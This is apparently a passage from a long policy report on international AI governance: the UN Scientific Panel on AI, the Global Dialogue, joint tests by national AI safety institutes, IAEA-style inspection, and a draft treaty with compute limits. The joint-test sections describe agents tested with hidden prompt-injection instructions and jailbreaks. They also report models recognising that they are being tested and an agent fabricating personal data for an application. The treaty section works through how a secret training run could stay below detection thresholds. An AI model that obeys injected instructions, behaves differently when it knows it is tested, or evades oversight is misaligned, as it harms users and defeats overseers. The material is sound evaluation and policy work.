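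The second annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The panel's members had started to publish thematic briefs by November, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The first planned subjects were the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

### How critics received it

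The most detailed criticism came from five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, one of whom, Virginia Dignum, had sat on Guterres's advisory body. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that readers could not check for bias, though they did not accuse anyone of it. The secretariat named its donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions, and nobody had published the members' declarations of interest. The Assembly had required the declarations but had not said that the public could see them. The IPCC also keeps its authors' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

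Tucker and colleagues also objected that the members had smoothed over their disagreements. The UN Panel's task is to document both consensus and disagreement, but a disclaimer describes the report's contents as a "broad consensus" and adds only that nobody has to endorse every point. For a government reading the report, this is the most important criticism. IPCC authors grade the certainty of each main finding, whereas the UN Panel gives readers a list of open questions near the end. In the rest of the report, a well-established result can look much like the outcome of one laboratory experiment. Britain's request for published procedures was aimed at this problem, and Tucker and colleagues found no account of how the members settled disputes.

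The critics' complaint about evidence is partly right. They pointed out that the panel's members criticised companies for testing themselves, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their example was the doubling time for software tasks, an estimate from METR, which does not sell AI models. But the panel may only synthesise existing research, so it has to use what is available, and developers produce a large share of the research on frontier AI.

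They also thought that the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered the everyday harms of existing systems less thoroughly. This criticism is less convincing, because five of the report's eight main findings are about concentration, languages, access, misinformation and human rights, or closely related subjects. But catastrophic risk does feature prominently in the executive summary, and the members did not explain how they ranked their topics, so it is hard to rule out that the ranking reflects the interests of prominent members.

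McNeil argued that the UN's own vision for AI would entrench the concentration of power that the panel had warned about. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thought that the panel had lost sight of the people who make and deploy AI systems, although he approved of a passage that traced harm to their decisions. A favourable commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised how quickly experts from different countries and disciplines had reached a high degree of consensus.

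### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good Global Summit, a large UN technology fair. All 193 member states had a right to attend. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives higher figures of 4,200 people and nearly 170 states. By either count, far more countries attended than the 28 at Bletchley, where one host decided whom to invite.

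Preparations took six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first. The difference is understandable, since most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and their citizens may not be able to use AI in their own language.

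Guterres opened the meeting by warning against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future, a term for having AI write software from loose instructions. He proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate.

The United States took part in the meeting at working level. In June, a State Department official had said that it opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave a speech about adopting AI, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. More than 60 ministers had come to Geneva, so sending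 an adviser to speak was also a message. Although the administration had called the Dialogue an overreach in February, it still preferred to be represented.

China sent its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, who spoke on bridging AI divides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). China had asked the UN Panel to treat this subject as a core issue, and could expect support on it from most developing countries. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

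Human rights divided the governments more than the agenda indicated. The EJIL: Talk! analysis found no mention of human rights in the national statements from Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights explicitly. The analysis concluded that neither rights nor basic principles of governance would provide common ground. It suggested that access to AI, and the ability to set conditions on that access, might produce commitments.

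### What the co-chairs reported

The Dialogue produced no declaration. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, which came out in September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. In shortened form:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
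2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
3. Governments and developers must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

These points are broad, yet governments have not endorsed them. A co-chairs' summary records what two ambassadors heard, so they do not have to negotiate each sentence, but no state has to stand by the result. The third point fits poorly with the national statements that left out human rights. It probably holds for child protection, because hardly any government would want to disagree about that in public.

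The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what the 2023 proposals were about. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised later in July were still mildly positive. More than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and could not see where it would lead, given the coming change of leadership at the UN and the state of relations between the major powers.

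### What governments must negotiate in New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to continue the UN Panel and the Dialogue.

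The resolution does not define "common understanding". The term clearly means something less than a treaty, and governments could satisfy it with a list of topics. But a common understanding requires states to agree, which the Geneva summary did not, and someone will have to draft a text they can accept.

Capacity-building is the easiest candidate. Governments ranked it first, and both China and the developing countries want it. It would also be the easiest subject to promise very little on. Safety is more difficult. The co-chairs could propose, for example, that governments prioritize independent testing of advanced models or the reporting of serious incidents. The UN Panel's findings support both, and the United States might accept them given its interest in "real-world harms". It would almost certainly not support a text that referred to new UN institutions.

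The co-chairs could then weaken the text until Washington accepted it, as India did with the New Delhi declaration, or go ahead with a large majority, as the Assembly did when it appointed the panel. But a majority can do little about frontier AI without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

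Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, wants the co-chairs to use the UN Panel's work as a guide throughout the consultations. But the next annual report is not due until the May meeting, so negotiators who start earlier will have to work from the preliminary report and any briefs published by then.

### Three scientific bodies compared

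The UN Panel, the Report and the IPCC all review existing research for governments without telling them what to do. They differ in who writes the text, who can change it and who pays for the work.

| | UN Panel | The Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the UN General Assembly | A team of writers under one chair | Volunteer scientists chosen by an elected bureau |
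| Government control of the text | None after appointment | Nominees comment; the chair decides | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Money | UN staff, three governments and a private fund | The British government provides the secretariat | Voluntary contributions from governments, with UN support |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Climate science, effects and responses |
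| Time between main reports | One year | About one year | Usually five to seven years |

On paper, the UN Panel is much freer than the IPCC because governments have no right to approve its text. They influence the panel when they appoint its members, and may do so again when they decide whether to continue it. Tucker and colleagues considered it unclear whether states would filter the panel's work as they do the IPCC's summaries. The resolution gives governments only the chance to express views, and the preliminary report states that the members had full discretion over its content.

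That freedom also makes the UN Panel's findings as easy for a minister to disown as those in Bengio's other report. Governments that approve an IPCC summary commit themselves to its findings, but nobody outside the UN Panel has approved any part of its report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. The 117 votes in the Panel's favour were only for its list of members.

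The UN Panel also had far less time than the IPCC to collect comments from outside reviewers. Its members described their first text as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, which meant that much of the outside scrutiny was still to come. This was a reasonable way to meet a July deadline, but it would be a poor model for the full report in 2027.

Funding is a weakness of all three. The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation whose wealth comes from the technology industry, and wrote that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities", so the UN's "existing resources" were evidently not enough. Relying on four donors is safer than relying on a single government, as the Report does, but any of the four can stop giving. The IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions, and it has survived since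 1988 partly because many governments contribute. Tucker and colleagues suggested that donors to the UN Panel pay into a common pool, so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular piece of work. Setting up the pool would cost little, and publishing the amounts would cost even less.

None of the three can demand private information. This hardly affects climate science, because most of the evidence is in published studies and public measurements, but it seriously limits the study of AI. The UN Panel has described developers' control over test results, and that control affects the Panel's own work as much as anyone else's.

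### Whether the two AI panels duplicate each other

The UN Panel and the Report overlap heavily on frontier AI. Both describe rapid progress, models that can recognise tests, weak methods of control and growing use of AI in cyberattacks. The UN Panel took the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the Report, which it cites repeatedly, including on the weakness of developers' own safety tests.

Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought that views of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because of these reports. A diplomat who finds the same warning in both might take the second as confirmation of the first, but the two warnings often rest on the same research.

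The UN Panel and the Report otherwise complement each other well. The UN Panel took up languages, education and children's rights, as well as bias, privacy and the environment, which the Report's second edition had dropped. The Report covers a narrower field in greater depth. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UN Panel has a wider membership. Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Pakistan, for example, each have a scientist on it but no nominee on the Report's advisory panel. A government that would ignore a document from a British secretariat may pay more attention to one that its own region helped write.

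Bengio's team could sensibly continue the detailed review of frontier AI while the UN Panel draws on it, checks it and places it in a wider account. Something like this already happens informally. But this arrangement leaves the UN Panel dependent on a publication that Britain could end, and nobody has said what would replace it. Merging the two under the UN would give the Report a permanent home. It would also expose the more technical work to the UN's politics and budget, and the exclusion of military AI might narrow what the Report could cover.

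Bengio's double role makes coordination easier, since one person knows what both groups are writing. It also gives a single scientist with strong public views a leading position in the two main international assessments of AI. He has the final say on the Report's text, but his influence on the UN Panel is more limited because he shares the chair with Ressa and has 38 other colleagues to persuade. When they presented the preliminary report in July, Bengio spoke about deceptive AI and possible catastrophic harm, while Ressa said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", as Xinhua reported. If the UN Panel's members published their disagreements, readers could judge how much the Panel adds to the Report.

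## Joint testing by national safety institutes

Unlike the UN Panel and Bengio's team, government safety institutes test AI models. Ten institutes have worked together in an international network since November 2024. By December 2026 they had published three joint tests, from which they learned more about the difficulty of testing than about the safety of any model.

### The founding members

The leaders who met in Seoul in May 2024 said they wanted to link their institutes, which first met as a network in San Francisco that November. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists as members the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul statement but did not join separately. Kenya, the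 only African member, had not endorsed it.

The members planned to do research on the risks of advanced AI, agree on good testing practice, interpret results in similar ways and help countries with less expertise. They would share results "as appropriate", but the mission statement does not require any member to test a particular model or to tell the others what it finds.

China was not among the founders, but the institutes can still examine Chinese models whose weights are public. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the institutes can test these models only after release, and the results don't cover models that Chinese developers are still working on.

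### One model, three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024 to find out whether three governments could give a model the same test and get the same results. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, and three well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models.

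*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that at first they could not. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

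The gap in the mathematics results arose because the teams' software used different methods to pick the final answer out of the model's text, and set different limits on how much the model could write while working towards it. The teams found this out only by exchanging code and reading the transcripts together.

The gap in reading comprehension came instead from how the teams prompted the model. This benchmark includes questions that the passage does not answer, to test whether a model will invent an answer. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. All three scores are valid, but the lower two show how the model performs with little help, while the American score is closer to what it can do with careful prompting. For dangerous capabilities, performance with careful prompting matters more,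 because a determined attacker would also put in that effort.

Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had given it worked examples only in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

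The members published their second test, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. They brought in native speakers for it, prepared 6,000 translated prompts, and ran them on two more models with public weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts tested whether the models' safeguards held on privacy, crime and intellectual property, and against "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

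A second AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages then checked its work. The automated grades looked fairly similar across languages. But *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the reviewers disagreed with them in several cases, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that relied on the automated grades alone could have concluded that safeguards worked equally well in every language. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, and asked for more precise grading rules.

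Britain also tested Mistral Large's hacking skills, using a public benchmark and one that France had developed. This time the members agreed on instructions and settings before they started, and spent less time afterwards working out why their numbers differed.

### Agents

The third test dealt with AI agents, and the network published it at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The full account, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), identifies the models only by letters.

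Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for actions such as reading files and sending messages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was vague or carried a risk the user had not noticed, and a careful agent would ask for clarification.

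Model A behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of cases on average and Model B in 23 per cent. These rates were well below those for ordinary conversation in the second test, although the models and tasks were different. The rates also partly measure incompetence, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, could not use the tools.

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. Canada's team found that hidden instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English, and that agents that began a harmful task in Farsi often didn't finish it. The team attributed this to the agents' difficulty using the tools in Farsi, and expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Someone had to read the transcripts to find this, because pass rates alone could not have shown it.

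The two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. For example, if an agent started on a malicious request and paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure while some judges passed it. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One produced false personal data for a social security application while advising that such "simulations" be used responsibly.

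Britain led the part on hacking and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They changed one setting at a time on two models to see what affected the score. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the instructions, removing a tool or doubling the amount of text an agent could use made little difference. Raising the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, made one model perform worse. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their detailed analysis but as Model F in their list of key findings.

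Faults in the test itself were harder to dismiss. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file or an unresponsive service, in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Stronger models would probably have found a way round most of these faults, but the scores may still understate what the two models could do. Understating a model's abilities is a worse error than overstating them when a test is meant to rule out a dangerous capability.

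### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three tests. In every test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya's role did grow, from reviewing answers in Kiswahili in the second test to writing ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, in the third. Singapore then ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system.

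Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Dividing the work this way is also efficient, since ten separate set-ups would repeat the problems of the first test. But Kenya's institute may have learned little about running a test on its own, and the automated judges worked badly in its language.

American participation fell over the same period. The US institute helped lead the first test and contributed to the hacking analysis in the second. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the full report on the second test's language work, does not list the US institute among the participants, and the institute took no part in the third test. Adan and colleagues found no joint test by the network after July 2025, but Singapore and South Korea followed up the work on leaks with a two-country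 test of agents doing routine office tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes that test.

### Where access comes from

An institute can download a model with public weights or pay to use a closed model that is commercially available, but it needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release. The network has not published a joint test of an unreleased model.

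Individual institutes test unreleased models under voluntary arrangements with the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Each arrangement is between a company and one government, so if OpenAI gives a model to the British institute, the institutes in Tokyo and Nairobi gain no right to see it.

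In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, which cites Politico. The stated aim was to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. An official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies." Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

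The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is long enough for a developer to release a model. Britain and the United States were both members of the network, but its mission statement gave Britain no grounds to object.

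Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed a bilateral partnership. Their institutes will share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Members seem to prefer agreements between two governments for the more sensitive work, which is understandable because a developer's secrets are more likely to stay confidential among two governments than among ten.

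### New names and a narrower purpose

In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris statement, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and told it to resist foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome.

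After a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted the omission of "safety". Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the joint tests better than the old one, since their organisers had said from the start that they were studying methods. But the founding members had also meant to suggest ways of reducing the risks of AI, which involves more than measurement.

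The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, written for independent evaluators outside government, covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and log and debug a test. Much of it stems from the problems of 2024. The members planned to work on agents next.

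Two of the leading institutes had a difficult year. Britain's institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident in August and had resumed most of its work by October. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American centre had no permanent leader in November, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were answering to the White House. The United States is still a member of the network, but the other members can't rely on it for much.

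### How much of an inspectorate this is

The network tests models, which is one of the jobs OpenAI's founders wanted an international authority to do, but it has none of the powers they proposed. It cannot enter a company's premises, demand a model, or find out whether a developer has an undisclosed, stronger model. It also has no agreed rules to enforce.

Supporters of this approach can argue that countries need common testing methods before they can have a treaty. Suppose a treaty barred the release of any model that scored above 80 per cent on some dangerous task. If the institutes' scores differed as much as they did in reading comprehension, American testers would find a model over the limit while British and Singaporean testers would clear it. Allies can settle such a difference by exchanging code, but rivals might accuse each other of cheating. The institutes have made real progress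 on common methods, at little cost.

The opposing argument is that better methods do not bring access to models, and that a group of mostly American allies has no obvious way to get it. The events of September 2026 and the American withdrawal from joint testing support this. Adan and colleagues argue that members should have direct access to models, lead at least part of each test and be free to publish, because taking part gives them little authority if others control the testing tools. They were writing mainly about African institutes, but their argument also suggests why China's absence is a problem, since China would have at least as much reason to reject a measuring system it had no part in designing.

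On the evidence so far, the critics are right about the network, because agreeing on how to log a test brings the ten institutes no closer to a right of entry, which would have to come from legislation or a treaty. But its supporters are right about the methods, which could outlast the group. Inspect, the British institute's testing software, is free for anyone to use, and several other national institutes, including the American one, already use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute should also consider research on verification, where they think it could act as a neutral intermediary because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers.

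## Inspection on the nuclear model

An inspector needs a right to enter a site even when the owner objects, and the network of safety institutes has no such right. The IAEA has one at nuclear sites in most countries because their governments have accepted it by treaty, which made the agency an attractive model for AI in 2023. But its methods depend on physical properties of uranium and plutonium that computer chips only partly share and AI models hardly share at all.

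### How the IAEA acquired its powers

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly. He wanted the nuclear powers to give it some of their uranium, which it would store and share out for peaceful uses. States agreed on a statute in 1956, and the IAEA began work in 1957. Little came of the uranium store. The agency's main task became checking that countries did not turn civilian nuclear technology into weapons, and it adopted its first rules for these checks in 1961.

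Those rules applied only to particular reactors or shipments. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, created a general duty. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and must accept IAEA safeguards (a system of declarations, accounting and inspections) on all their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995.

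The system still had a large gap, because inspectors mostly went where a state had told them to look. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA then began to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This work led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement under which a state gives much more information and lets inspectors look for undeclared material.

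It took 17 years after Eisenhower's speech to establish a general duty to accept inspection, and another 27 to give inspectors reasonable means of finding what a state had hidden.

### How safeguards work

A state without nuclear weapons first signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on specified items. The five nuclear-weapon states each offer a list of facilities, from which the IAEA selects some to inspect. According to the IAEA, 191 states had one of these types of agreement in force in June 2025.

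The state then declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility, including its layout and the route material takes through it. The state must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors use the designs to decide where to take measurements.

Operators also keep accounts of all the material that enters and leaves, and regularly compare them with what is physically there. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the two rarely match exactly because of measurement errors, which could hide small thefts. The IAEA also plans for cruder tricks, such as false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

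The agency decides how large a loss matters using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming everything else was ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
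| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | The same |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The conversion times determine how often inspectors must visit. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran.

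IAEA inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency then draws a yearly conclusion about each state. It reported that it applied safeguards in 190 states that year and reached conclusions for 175. The other 15 had an old form of agreement, meant for countries with very little nuclear material, that gives inspectors too little information to reach a conclusion. The agency can draw its strongest conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only for states with an Additional Protocol. According to the EU, 75 states received that conclusion.

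If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's director general tells its 35-state Board of Governors. The board asks the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its help.

These inspections are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The verification budget comes to about €130,000 for each site inspected in 2024. But the funding is not secure. The agency's 180 members refused an increase even to cover inflation, and more than half of them had not paid their contributions, according to the EU's statement on the agency's finances, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*.

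### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until 1992. It then declared a small amount of plutonium, supposedly from a single experiment. IAEA analysts tested samples from the plant and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores, and in February 1993 the agency demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty, which any member may do with three months' notice.

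The board reported the breach to the Security Council in April, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The accounting had worked well, since inspectors caught a false declaration within a year of their first visit. But the states that received the warning could not agree on what to do. An AI inspectorate would run the same risk, however good its instruments.

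Iran shows how inspectors can lose track of material they had already counted. They have had no access to the Iranian sites that were attacked militarily in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA (2026) reported that it still could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, about ten significant quantities at Iran's level of enrichment. The agency aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month. After the United States and Iran reached an agreement in June 2026, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called for a "very strong" verification system in Iran (Hürriyet Daily News' *'Very strong' nuclear verification needed in Iran after war*).

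### A draft treaty for superintelligence

To apply this system to AI, governments would first have to choose something to count. Nearly all inspection proposals would count chips, because the other main ingredients, data and algorithms, are information that anyone can copy.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The draft follows the IAEA's steps quite closely.

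| Step | Nuclear material | AI under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The state signs a safeguards agreement | The state joins the treaty and bans large training runs at home |
| Declare | All nuclear material and the design of each facility | Within 120 days, every large cluster of chips, with its location, chip types and serial numbers |
| Keep accounts | Records of material in and out, and regular stocktaking | An updated register every 90 days; 14 days' notice before chips move; broken chips count until inspectors certify their destruction |
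| Admit inspectors | Visits, samples, seals and cameras | Continuous monitoring of declared chips; access to suspected sites within 24 hours |
| Answer for breaches | The Board of Governors, then the Security Council | A council led by the United States and China, then sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack |

The counterpart of the significant quantity is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. The developer would have to show the treaty's technical staff all its code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also ban further training above 10^23 operations for models that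 existed when the treaty took effect.

These limits are strict. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict which scale of training will produce a dangerous model. They compare their proposal to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its members scrap warships they already had.

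A cluster would come under inspection if it had more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals would have to register.

New chips would be easier to track than old ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines they require. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but it already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States, and that arrangement could serve as a precedent.

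The weakest part of the draft is its procedure for inspecting suspected sites. Every member of the treaty's council must consent to such an inspection, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. They expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own satellites, spies and informers, and the draft obliges members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. That would help with detection but would not get inspectors into a site.

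### How many chips a banned run needs

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical speed at 16-bit precision, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A run of 10^24 operations then takes 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds on one chip. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run needs about 29,000 chip-days, which is 1,000 chips for 29 days or 10,000 chips for about three days.

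The chance of detecting a secret run depends on the number of chips in one place. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, and that sites with 100,000 are hard to hide. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A secret run at the treaty's limit might therefore go undetected. At 2025 prices, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford.

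If a better algorithm halves the number of operations needed for the same result, a cheat can finish in two weeks with the same 1,000 chips, or in 29 days with 500. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year, which means that it halves about every seven and a half months.

| Operations needed for the same model | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Time on 16 unregistered chips |
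|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 1,000 | 5 years |
| Half as many | 14,500 | 500 | 2.5 years |
| A ninth (after two years) | 3,200 | 110 | 7 months |
| A twenty-seventh (after three years) | 1,100 | 37 | 10 weeks |

After three years, a small company could need only ten weeks to do what the treaty was meant to ban, using chips it would not have to declare. Scher and colleagues assume faster chip use than in this example, and by their figures the 16 chips would need only two years even at the start.

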